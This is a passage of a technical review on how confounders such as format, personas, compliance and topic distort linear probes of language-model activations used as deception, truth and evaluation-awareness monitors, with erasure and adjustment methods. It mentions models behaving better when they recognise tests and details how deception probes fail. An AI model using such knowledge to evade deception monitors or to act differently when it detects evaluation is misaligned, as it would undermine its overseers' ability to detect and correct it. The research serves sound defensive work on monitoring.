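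Removing one concept can make others harder to predict, even without repeated projections. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025) removed a single gender direction from image embeddings, and the AUROC for predicting hair colour in the worst-scoring group fell from 0.755 to 0.629. A modified projection restored it to 0.752, but image search results were then more skewed by gender than after the full projection.

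LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which dates from 2023, replaces the trained covariate probe with a formula. For a single numerical or yes-or-no covariate, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives it as

r(c) = c − σσ′Σ_c⁻¹(c − μ) / (σ′Σ_c⁻¹σ),

where σ lists the covariance of each coordinate with the covariate, and μ and Σ_c are the mean and covariance of all the activations. Afterwards, no coordinate is correlated with the covariate, so no linear predictor of the covariate has a lower squared error than a constant. Among the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) points out that, once fitted, LEACE needs only the activation, whereas least-squares residualising also needs the covariate. It also gives a case in which the covariate has as many dimensions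 as the data and LEACE erases everything.

LEACE works well for some purposes. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used it to remove a document's source or language from text embeddings, and found larger gains when that attribute dominated the embedding. But it aims for a score that is uncorrelated with the covariate. In the two-concept example, only one direction is left after LEACE removes topic. Deception moves the score along it by 0.50 noise units, and topic moves it by −0.40. The average difference between trading and cooking transcripts is then

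−0.40 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.

The averages match only because topic lowers the score by as much as the extra deception in trading transcripts raises it. On the training mix, this score has an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.71 for the covariate-invariant score.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is general. If a yes-or-no target and covariate are correlated, no edit can make the average activations equal across the covariate's values, both overall and within each value of the target, without also removing all linear information about the target. The equation above shows why. If the overall difference is zero and deception still has an effect, topic must have an effect in the opposite direction. A later variant called SPLINCE (summarised in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, 2026) also keeps the activations'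 covariance with the target unchanged. It has the same conflict because it still equalises the overall averages. In the two-concept example, it leaves the same score as LEACE on a different scale.

He and colleagues instead equalise the averages separately within each value of the target, a method they call TC-LEACE. In the example, this removes b₂ and leaves the covariate-invariant score. Fitting TC-LEACE requires examples labelled for both target and covariate, but it can then be applied to unlabelled examples. They developed it so that hospitals could share image embeddings without revealing more private information than necessary. In their test on chest X-rays, the target was a collapsed lung and the covariate was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. LEACE had reduced the accuracy of a linear probe for collapsed lungs, and TC-LEACE recovered most of that loss.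 Within each diagnosis, the embeddings revealed about as much about chest tubes after TC-LEACE as they did after LEACE.

TC-LEACE therefore loses as much separation as the covariate-invariant score when the loadings overlap. A slanted projection can preserve the target's full length, but *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that it must then stretch other components, and that this stretching increases as the two directions get closer.

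These guarantees all apply only to linear probes on the data used for fitting. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) reports that erasing quadratic information as well backfired, and recommends caution with methods that do this. Information can also survive linear erasure in other forms. In the astronomy model, LEACE erased a measure of a galaxy's spatial extent from the activations, but after one more attention step, linear probes could read it nearly as well as before the erasure.

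### Making concept directions orthogonal

Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation takes a list of directions and removes from each one its overlap with those before it, so the results are orthogonal whatever the model is like. Palit and colleagues applied it to probe directions for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. They report that no two corrected directions had a cosine above 0.069 and conclude that orthogonality is a property of the model's geometry. Only the cosines before the correction could support that conclusion.

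The result also depends on the order of the concepts. With the true loadings in the two-concept example, if topic comes first, the deception direction becomes b₁ − 0.6b₂, which gives the covariate-invariant score. If deception comes first, its direction stays b₁, so the score still moves by 0.6 with topic. With several concepts, only the last one has its overlap with all the others removed.

Even putting topic first doesn't make the score covariate-invariant if the directions are probe weights. The score's weights must be orthogonal to topic's loading, and the weights of a topic probe trained on correlated data differ from that loading. If we train linear discriminants for both concepts on the original mix and make the deception weights orthogonal to the topic weights, deception moves the resulting score by 0.53 noise units and topic moves it by −0.36. This is almost the same overcorrection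 as with LEACE.

### Adjusting for many concepts at once

A team with dozens of labelled concepts may first want to know which ones matter. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) uses inverse regression to test this. It fits an "encoding probe" that predicts the activations from several sets of labels, then drops one set and measures how much the error rises. If including grammatical category doesn't lower the error when word identity is already included, a probe for grammatical category may just be detecting word identity.

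This becomes unstable when there are many correlated labels and few examples. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) introduces ICON, a method for medical image models that is meant to be more robust. ICON finds the weighted sum of the labels and the weighted sum of the layer's coordinates that have the highest covariance, subtracts what they explain, and repeats. It then divides the variance explained by each pair of sums among the labels. The label with the largest weight comes first and gets all the variance it can explain, and each later label gets only what it adds. ICON separately reports any variance that no label explains.

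Rane and colleagues tested ICON on 90 networks trained on synthetic images, where they could calculate each concept's true share of the variance. Their error measure runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for none. In the last two hidden layers, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, while those of the best alternatives were 0.52 and 0.39. They also included concepts that had no effect on the images but were correlated with concepts that did. As this correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance of these concepts grew at least eightfold when measured with linear probes, but by at most a fifth when measured with ICON.

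Another test used a skin-cancer classifier trained only on images without a microscope-lens artefact. In the test images, the artefact often accompanied melanoma. The linear probe gave the artefact up to 12% of the total importance, while ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers. For a network that detected binge drinking from brain scans, ICON attributed the output mainly to the person's sex. Retraining the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated reduced its accuracy from 60.0% to 53.3%, where chance is 50%.

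ICON's rule for shared variance makes its results hard to interpret as partial associations. If topic has a slightly larger weight than deception, ICON assigns topic all the variance the two share, and a small change in the data could reverse the order. The rule suits a simulation in which 85 of the 100 available concepts had no effect on the images, but it would do worse if two correlated concepts both mattered. ICON also describes a whole layer and doesn't score individual transcripts, so it can help audit a monitor but can't replace one. For auditing a probe's final score, ordinary regression may be enough. When Rane and colleagues analysed the networks' single-number outputs, the drop in explained variance from removing a concept was about as accurate as ICON, with an error of 0.14 compared with ICON's 0.15.

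Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, adjusted one feature at a time. They used sparse autoencoders to extract 4,285 features from embeddings of CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, then tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 later diagnoses. They found 4,463 significant associations. To see which ones other variables could explain, they used double machine learning with the model

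log-odds of the diagnosis = θT + r(W),

where T is the feature, W contains the covariates, and r can be any function. One set of flexible models estimates r, and another predicts T from W. The method subtracts the predicted value of T and estimates θ from what remains. Small errors in either set of models have little effect on θ, because their first-order effects cancel. Each patient scan gets its predictions from models fitted to other scans, which limits overfitting.

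After adjustment for up to ten other features and six patient characteristics, such as age and smoking, only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (27%) remained. A feature for fluid in the abdomen lost 54 of its 68 associations, which makes sense because many serious illnesses cause such fluid. A feature for cirrhosis, one of those illnesses, kept six of its nine associations with liver disease.

The choice of covariates is the weak point. Holland and colleagues left out any feature whose correlation with the tested feature was 0.35 or more, because it might be a mediator or a near-duplicate. But strongly correlated features can also be the most important confounders. For example, when the team tested an enlarged spleen, the rule excluded liver disease, which can cause the spleen to enlarge. They acknowledge that the results were sensitive to the threshold. The same approach could test whether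 a feature of a language model predicts deception after adjusting for topic and format, but it would give a separate coefficient for each feature rather than a combined score.

The table compares the methods for a monitor that reads one target.

| Method | Labels needed in training | Labels needed at run time | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed data or reweighting | Target and covariates | None | Marginal association if target and covariates were uncorrelated |
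| Matched pairs | Target, plus texts matched on everything else | None | Marginal association with shared attributes balanced |
| Conditional probing | Target and covariates | Covariates | Partial association |
| Residualising on covariates alone | Target and covariates | Covariates | Score uncorrelated with the covariates |
| Refitting with covariates as inputs | Target and covariates | None for the activation's part; covariates for the full prediction | Partial association |
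| INLP or LEACE | Covariates for removal, target for the probe | None | Score uncorrelated with the covariates, if removal succeeds |
| TC-LEACE | Target and covariates on the same examples | None | Covariate-invariant score |
| Gram–Schmidt | Every concept in the list | None | Depends on the order and on the directions used |
| ICON | Target and covariates | Gives no score for individual texts | Share of a layer's variance, with overlaps assigned to the dominant concept |
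| Double machine learning, as in Glyph | Target and covariates | Gives no combined score | Partial association of one feature at a time |

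## What happens when probes are tested against their confounders

To find out whether a probe reads its target or a confounder, researchers have to build test cases in which the two would give different results. Several 2026 studies did this for probes of evaluation, truth and deception, and most of the probes performed poorly.

### Evaluation context and prompt format

A model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than in real use. Researchers therefore train probes for evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. They usually contrast benchmark questions with ordinary user messages. But benchmark questions also have a distinctive layout, such as four options marked A to D.

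Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed context (evaluation or deployment) with format (benchmark or casual) to separate the two in Llama-3.1-8B. The evaluation prompts in benchmark format were questions from standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, and the casual ones were opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark. The casual deployment prompts were user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Devbunova had a language model rewrite ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems to get deployment prompts in benchmark format.

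The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual user messages, matched for length. A second probe was trained on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
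| Deployment, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was almost purely a format detector, and layout mattered much more than style. When Devbunova rewrote user messages in an academic tone without changing their layout, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. The results were similar at every layer tested, from 8 to 31.

The second probe's figures probably overstate how well it works. Its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, while the standard probe was tested on two groups absent from its training data. All the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, so the second probe could have learned to recognise that source. The opening line of a casual dialogue is labelled an evaluation prompt only because of the dataset it came from, so the standard probe's 0% is not clearly a mistake.

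The 94.5% is firmer evidence, but it too is ambiguous, because a model might take a multiple-choice layout as a sign that it is being tested. It would then be wrong about the rewritten messages, and a probe that detected this mistaken belief would be working correctly. The experiment covers only one model and can't show whether the probe detects the format itself or a belief the model forms from the format.

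The data used to score such probes can have the same flaw. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined a set of 400 items that three earlier studies had used. Its "testing" items are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and its "deployment" items are real user requests. A classifier given only word counts separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993.

Noël also scored directions that contained no information about evaluation. He built them by taking the contrast pairs from one of the earlier studies and flipping the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging. Each score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. These directions reached 70% to 116% of that study's published scores. Two groups of text that differ in so many ways will differ somewhat along almost any direction, and taking the best layer increases the score further.

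### The wording of the contrast prompts

A probe built from the difference between two averages also depends on the prompts used to build it. Noël wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use, and combined each with the same tasks. Subtracting the average activations for each pair of evaluation and ordinary-use descriptions gave 36 directions per model. He then checked whether the scores rose with model size across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

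The table shows three results, with only the deployment prompt changed between them. The evaluation prompt describes a trial monitored by human supervisors. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the parameter count.

| Deployment prompt | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
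| A model serving an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across the 36 pairs of descriptions, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with model size, and both of their correlations lie within this range.

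Four models are very few for a correlation, so the reversals could have been noise. Noël tested this by splitting the scoring items into halves and computing each slope on both halves separately. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.87 after a standard correction for the smaller samples, so the slopes depend mainly on the prompts, not the choice of items. The sign of the slope also changed with the prompts in six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models.

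More scoring items would not solve the problem. Suppose a researcher averages over k pairs of descriptions and n blocks of items. The reliability of a comparison between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

reliability = V_m / (V_m + V_mp/k + V_mi/n + V_r/(kn)).

V_m is the variance between models, V_mp is the variance due to the models ranking differently under different prompts, V_mi is the equivalent for items, and V_r is the remainder. For the Qwen2.5 models, one pair of descriptions and one block of items gave a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because V_mp is so large. With four blocks of items, unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.54. On OLMo-2, about ten pairs would reach 0.80, a conventional standard.

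The directions also varied. Two directions from the same pair of descriptions but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the prompts. If the models do represent evaluation itself, that common part is a more plausible place to look for it than any single direction.

Noël criticizes only the method and makes no claim about whether models represent evaluation. One of the published scaling results also held up after the only correction he could apply, which was to subtract the advantage gained by choosing the best layer. The correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.56.

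### Truth, compliance and personas

A lie detector needs a standard of truth, which is harder to choose when the model is role-playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as its default helpful assistant. They wrote prompts for 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist. Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the assistant and once as a persona, for a total of 8,916 responses.

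In these data, a probe can infer the label from the system prompt, because every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore added a shared-persona test, which puts both answers after the persona prompt. For example, the conspiracy theorist's prompt precedes both a statement that the Moon landing was real and a statement that the government faked it. A probe can no longer do well by recognising the prompt. The test also reverses two correlations, because the true answer is now less likely and out of character.

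Three further datasets each set truth against one covariate:

- **Likelihood:** The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, the wrong answer to the next question is always more likely than the right one.
- **Persona belief:** The prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. The false answer agrees with the character.
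- **Compliance:** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the true answer is "(13)" and the false one is "[11]". Other prompts demand round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't reveal the label.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published probes, a chat-adapted version of one of them, and a new probe of their own. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A probe that reads only the reversed covariate would score 0.

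| Probe and its training data | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth: true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie: the same, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE: instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
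| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay: characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Zou RepE: instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Cooney Did-You-Lie: answers to that follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy DolusChat: true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
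| MacDiarmid: "yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description: "yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Eight of the nine existing probes scored below 0.4 on compliance. The exception, the Self-Description probe, scored 0.000 on persona belief. The DolusChat probe ranked the false but correctly formatted answer as more truthful in 97% of comparisons.

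Results on the shared-persona test were less uniform. The DolusChat probe kept an AUROC of 0.901 even though the true answers broke character. Breaking character evidently affects its score differently from breaking a rule about brackets, so a single compliance test can't cover every kind of compliance.

The Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Unnatural text alone doesn't explain this drop. The true answers may have been words the model would not have produced in that role, but the probe scored 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant prompt, which makes the false answers the unnatural ones.

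Von Klinski and colleagues train the new probe partly on prompts that demand the wrong answer. One prompt tells the model to always say "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The model must disobey the instruction to answer correctly, so compliance no longer predicts the label. Because they designed the training data to break this correlation, a perfect score on the compliance test isn't surprising. The score of 0.976 on shared personas is more informative, since the training data contained no personas of this kind.

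A comparison of intermediate versions shows that both the training data and the probe's token position contributed to the improvement. Moving the original truth probe from the last token of the statement to the end-of-turn token raised its shared-persona AUROC from 0.607 to 0.898, but its compliance score rose only from 0.070 to 0.164. The forced wrong answers solved the compliance problem and also raised the chat version's shared-persona score from 0.885 to about 0.975.

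### False statements that deceive nobody

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) label role-play in nearly the opposite way. They count a false statement as honest if it comes from a character's limited knowledge or from a game that both sides understand. On Llama 3.3 70B, they tested the original versions of two probes in the table: Goldowsky-Dill's instruction-trained probe and the one trained on role-played scenarios.

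All the test responses were honest under this definition, so every alert was a false positive. On sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactual statements and lines recited by an actor, both probes had false-positive rates between 87% and 100%. On translations, paraphrases and answers from a visiting alien, the rates were below 36%. On answers from a medieval peasant, the role-play probe raised an alert 96% of the time and the instruction-trained probe 4%.

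The recited, translated and paraphrased lines all came from the same kind of deceptive dialogue, so deceptive content alone doesn't explain the alerts. The translations and paraphrases also contained ordinary remarks from a helpful assistant, which may have lowered the score when Gupta and colleagues averaged it over the response. The alien may have a low rate simply because it was telling the truth, as it does in the example they print, where it correctly names Russia as the largest country.

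Because this test has no deceptive responses, it can't show whether the probes still rank deceptive responses above honest ones when both are sarcastic. Sarcasm might raise both scores by the same amount, as trading raised the SR score in the two-concept example. An operator who knew that a response was sarcastic could then adjust the threshold. But if honest and deceptive sarcastic responses get the same scores, no threshold can separate them. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes under the conditions they tested.

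A probe that flags the medieval physician's false answers would satisfy von Klinski and colleagues, but Gupta and colleagues would count those flags as false positives. Both studies are reasonable, but they test for different targets. A team has to decide whether its monitor should detect falsehood or an intention to mislead before it can tell which covariates are confounders.

### Equal accuracy, unequal dependence

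A team that compares several probes will usually pick the one with the highest AUROC. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a small example of why this can fail. Let T be a yes-or-no target and N a yes-or-no covariate, both coded as 0 or 1, and consider the scores

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1.

Every positive example scores at least 1 under s₂, and every negative example scores at most α. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, but s₂ changes with N.

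Klein measured this dependence in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. He trained 70 ordinary linear probes for each model and setting, varying the layer, method and penalty strength. The target and covariate agreed in 90% of the training examples. He then edited texts so that only the covariate changed, and calculated sensitivity as the average change in score divided by the gap between the target's two classes. A sensitivity of 1 means that changing the covariate moves the score as far as changing the target does.

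The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The range covers probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01. The last three columns give the average sensitivity of the probe that each selection rule picked.

| Target and covariate | Best AUROC | Range among equivalent probes | Highest AUROC | Best on conflicting cases | Same rule, with erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
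| Opinion of service; opinion of food | 0.966 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Surgeon or nurse; gender | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Negative review; negation | 0.992 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Negative review; first person | 0.993 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Rewriting only the opinion of the food in restaurant reviews moved some "service" scores most of the way to the opposite class. More accurate probes weren't reliably less sensitive to confounders. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings and models.

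The two review settings help show that a probe's dependence on a covariate comes from the correlation in its training data, even if the covariate has no natural connection with the target. In ordinary Amazon reviews, negation is much more common in negative reviews, while first-person wording is about equally common in both kinds. Yet when Klein built the same correlation into both training sets, the probes depended at least as much on first-person wording as on negation.

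Training on uncorrelated data removed most of the average effect. In three of the four settings, the average sensitivity of the most accurate probes was then within 0.08 of zero. In the restaurant reviews, average sensitivity still reached 0.28 for some Qwen probes, partly because the directions for food and service overlapped, with cosines between 0.65 and 0.83. Changes in individual texts can also cancel out in the average. Among the competitive Qwen probes, some edits raised the score and others lowered it, so the median average shift was only 0.07 while the median absolute shift was 0.25.

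A team that can't collect uncorrelated data can still use Klein's alternative rule, which picks the probe with the highest AUROC on development cases where the covariate contradicts the target. The rule requires covariate labels but no edited texts, and it lowered ordinary AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. Adding probes trained after erasing the covariate's effect within each target class further reduced sensitivity to the covariate, with an AUROC loss of at most 0.007.

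A weakness of this rule is that a score based only on the covariate, with its sign reversed, would also classify every conflicting case correctly. A team should therefore also check accuracy on ordinary data, as Klein did.

The edits are another source of uncertainty. Two language models checked that each edit changed only the covariate, and the results in the table use only edits that both accepted. Two other language models later judged that 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text. None of the four settings concerns deception or another safety target, so the results are weak evidence of how sensitive a particular monitor will be.

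### Confounders that nobody tested

On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of 0.171 on shared personas, which means that it ranked the false answer as more truthful in 83% of comparisons. Without that test, it would have looked like an excellent monitor, because its AUROC was 1.000 with separate prompts, on likelihood and on persona belief, and 0.990 on compliance. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that further confounders are probably still to be found.

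Several small dependences may also have added up. Suppose a score is T + 0.6N₁ + 0.6N₂, where N₁ is compliance and N₂ is likelihood. If a test reverses only compliance, true answers get 1 and false ones get 0.6, so the AUROC is perfect. The same happens if a test reverses only likelihood. If both are reversed together, as on shared personas, true answers still get 1 but false ones get 1.2, so the AUROC is 0. A perfect AUROC on a confounder test shows that the target outweighs the covariate in that test, but the score may still depend on the covariate.

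The scores alone cannot rule out either explanation, and a team's next step depends on which is true. Tests that reverse several known covariates together can expose small dependences that add up, but no test of known covariates will find one that nobody has thought of. For example, if the score includes a term 2U, where U is an unlabelled covariate that stays constant in every test set, the term raises all the scores equally and leaves every AUROC unchanged. The monitor can still fail as soon as U starts to vary. Klein therefore treats a pass as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a probe measures its target.

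The same training data can produce a probe that passes on one model and fails on another. Probes trained on DolusChat had a compliance AUROC of 0.032 on Llama 3.3, 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4. Averages can also hide poor results on individual test cases. The new probe averaged 0.900 on shared personas for Gemma 3 but scored only 0.693 on the persona of a British wizard from Harry Potter.

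### What a failed probe leaves open

A defender of probes can reply that none of these failures shows that the concept is missing from the activations, and the compliance test supports this. In Llama 3.3, the chat version of the truth probe scored 0.105, while the new probe scored 1.000 after training on much the same statements plus the forced wrong answers. The activations contained the information, but the earlier training data had led the probe to a different direction.

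A probe can also fail because its direction changes with context, or because the information isn't encoded linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered grammatical structure in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes that a negative result shows only that a linear probe couldn't read the property at the chosen point in the network.

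Sometimes the test is simply too small. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes for demographic attributes such as gender, which many texts don't mention at all. Suppose a share α of the texts contains evidence of the attribute, and the two classes of such texts are s noise units apart. If all other texts lie midway between the classes, the best possible AUROC is

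α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The three terms cover random pairs in which both texts contain evidence, only one does, or neither does. With α = 0.3, the AUROC can't exceed 0.755, however far apart the classes are.

Hai and Li also estimate how large α must be for a test to detect anything. With a separation of one noise unit, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, about half the texts in a balanced test set of 100 must contain evidence. With 400 texts, about a quarter is enough. Below these levels, an AUROC close to 0.5 is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

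The reply has limits, because it could be used to excuse any number of failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if every attempted probe fails, we have strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the information is absent. The strength of that evidence depends on how different the attempts were. Eight probes failed the compliance test on Llama 3.3, but von Klinski and colleagues suspect that the probes' training data shared the same correlation between truth and compliance. If so, these failures are much weaker evidence than eight independent failures would be.

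## Where the assumptions fail for activations and sparse features

An SR score holds all the evidence about its label only if the statistical model behind it is correct. That model makes assumptions about how labels change the activations, how the noise behaves and which labels the team has recorded, and several of these are doubtful for language models. A failed assumption can weaken the score or even reverse it.

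### Effects that change with context

The model adds up the effects of the labels, so deception must move the average activation by the same vector in trading transcripts as in cooking transcripts. Research on truth probes gives a clear exception. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, set out to explain why probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", fail on statements containing "not". They approximated each activation as

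a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Going from false to true moves the activation by 2(t_G + t_P) in affirmative statements and by 2(t_G − t_P) in negated ones. This is an inverse regression with an interaction between truth and negation. It comes close to an SR projection, but Bürger and colleagues then projected activations onto t_G itself, without using the noise covariance.

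If the noise is uncorrelated and has equal variances, a score fitted only to affirmative statements has weights t_G + t_P. Going from false to true in negated statements changes that score by 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²). The score is therefore useless for negated statements if the two vectors are equally long, and inverted if t_P is longer.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this inversion in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 to layer 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G only about 10%. They were about equal at layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, and t_G was dominant by the middle of the network. A team can therefore avoid much of this interaction by choosing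 a later layer. This helps less with harder statements. When the model had to do arithmetic or count several cities, truth became readable only in later layers, and its direction varied more from layer to layer.

The other remedy is to include the interaction in the model. The sufficient score for truth is then z_G + p z_P, where z_G and z_P are the SR scores for the two vectors. Using this score requires knowing whether the statement is negated. An additive model fitted to equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements would keep only z_G. If the vectors are orthogonal and equally long, and z_G alone has an AUROC of 0.76, adding p z_P raises the AUROC to 0.84.

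A team can only include interactions it has thought of. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B as it processed "yes" or "no" answers. Telling the model that it was "opposite day" reversed the probe's output, so the researchers added opposite-day prompts to the training data. After a conversation about the model's consciousness, the new probe's output still reversed on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" It also reversed on questions about chakras after a role-play about them, but hardly changed on basic science questions.

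The effect of truth therefore depended on both the conversation and the question's relevance to it, and changing the threshold can't correct a reversed score. The reversal occurred even when Lampinen and colleagues pasted in a conversation that the model hadn't produced, but the change was much weaker after a clearly fictional story. The probe may have been measuring which answer suited the model's role. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0% after the role-play. The study covers only a few conversations, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

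Even meaningless context can affect a truth score. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" before a hypothesis such as "The children are wet", then replaced the premise with random characters. In Llama 2 7B, the random characters typically moved the truth score 0.68 to 1.04 times as far as the real premise did for probes trained without premises. For probes trained with premises, the ratio fell to between 0.41 and 0.57. The score compares an affirmed version of each hypothesis with a denied version, so a context that raised both equally would largely cancel out. Much of the shift is therefore probably a change in the effect of truth, which an additive covariate can't represent.

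Numerical tasks show the same problem. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that adding the separate effects of a mean and a standard deviation did not reproduce the activations for the two together.

To test additivity, a team can fit the inverse regression with and without interactions and check which version better predicts activations on held-out transcripts. It can also estimate the deception loading separately for each topic and compare the estimates, using random splits within one topic to measure how much two estimates differ by chance. The test data should include kinds of conversation absent from training, because the probe that Lampinen and colleagues trained worked on opposite day but failed elsewhere.

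### Unequal noise

For Gaussian data, a weighted sum is sufficient only if the noise has the same covariance in deceptive and honest transcripts. Deception can take many forms, which is one reason to expect the covariances to differ. Suppose half of the deceptive transcripts conceal something, which raises a coordinate by 2 noise units, and the other half invent something, which lowers it by 2. The average doesn't change, so the coordinate's loading is zero, but its variance is 5 in deceptive transcripts and 1 in honest ones. The coordinate has an AUROC of 0.5, while its absolute value has an AUROC of 0.86.

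Noise can also differ between covariates, even for a covariate-invariant score, because only the score's average is invariant. Suppose an operator sets a threshold that 1% of honest cooking transcripts exceed. If the score's standard deviation is 1.5 times as large for trading transcripts, 6% of honest trading transcripts will exceed the threshold.

A few hundred transcripts are far too few to compare two full covariance matrices with 4,096 rows each. But a team can compare the classes' variances for the SR score and along the directions in which the residuals vary most. It can then add the squares of the score and of the projections onto those directions to the forward regression. If held-out predictions improve, the linear score was missing evidence.

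### Covariates without labels

The theorem covers only the covariates in the model. If the team leaves out a covariate U, the inverse regression estimates

estimated deception loading = true deception loading + δ · (loading of U),

where δ is how much more common U is in deceptive transcripts than in honest ones, after adjusting for the labelled covariates. In the two-concept example, leaving out topic gives δ = 0.8 on the training mix.

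For deception, one plausible omitted covariate is whether an answer suits the model's assigned role. Natarajan and colleagues describe a model told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting or playing down information. Their default deception probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive, while a probe trained to detect overt lies classified it as honest. They suggest that the default probe may flag a true answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The default probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

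No test can prove the list of covariates is complete, but the residuals can reveal some omissions. After subtracting the fitted effects of all the labels, a team can find the directions along which the residuals vary most and read the transcripts at both ends of each. If one end is mostly fiction, the team should label fiction and refit. A large change in the deception loading means that omitting the fiction label had affected the earlier estimate.

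### Deception as several concepts

The theorem also assumes that the target is one concept with one loading. Natarajan and colleagues examined this assumption for deception in Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learns the difference between the model's activations under an honest and a dishonest system prompt, with the same factual statement as the response to both. They wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

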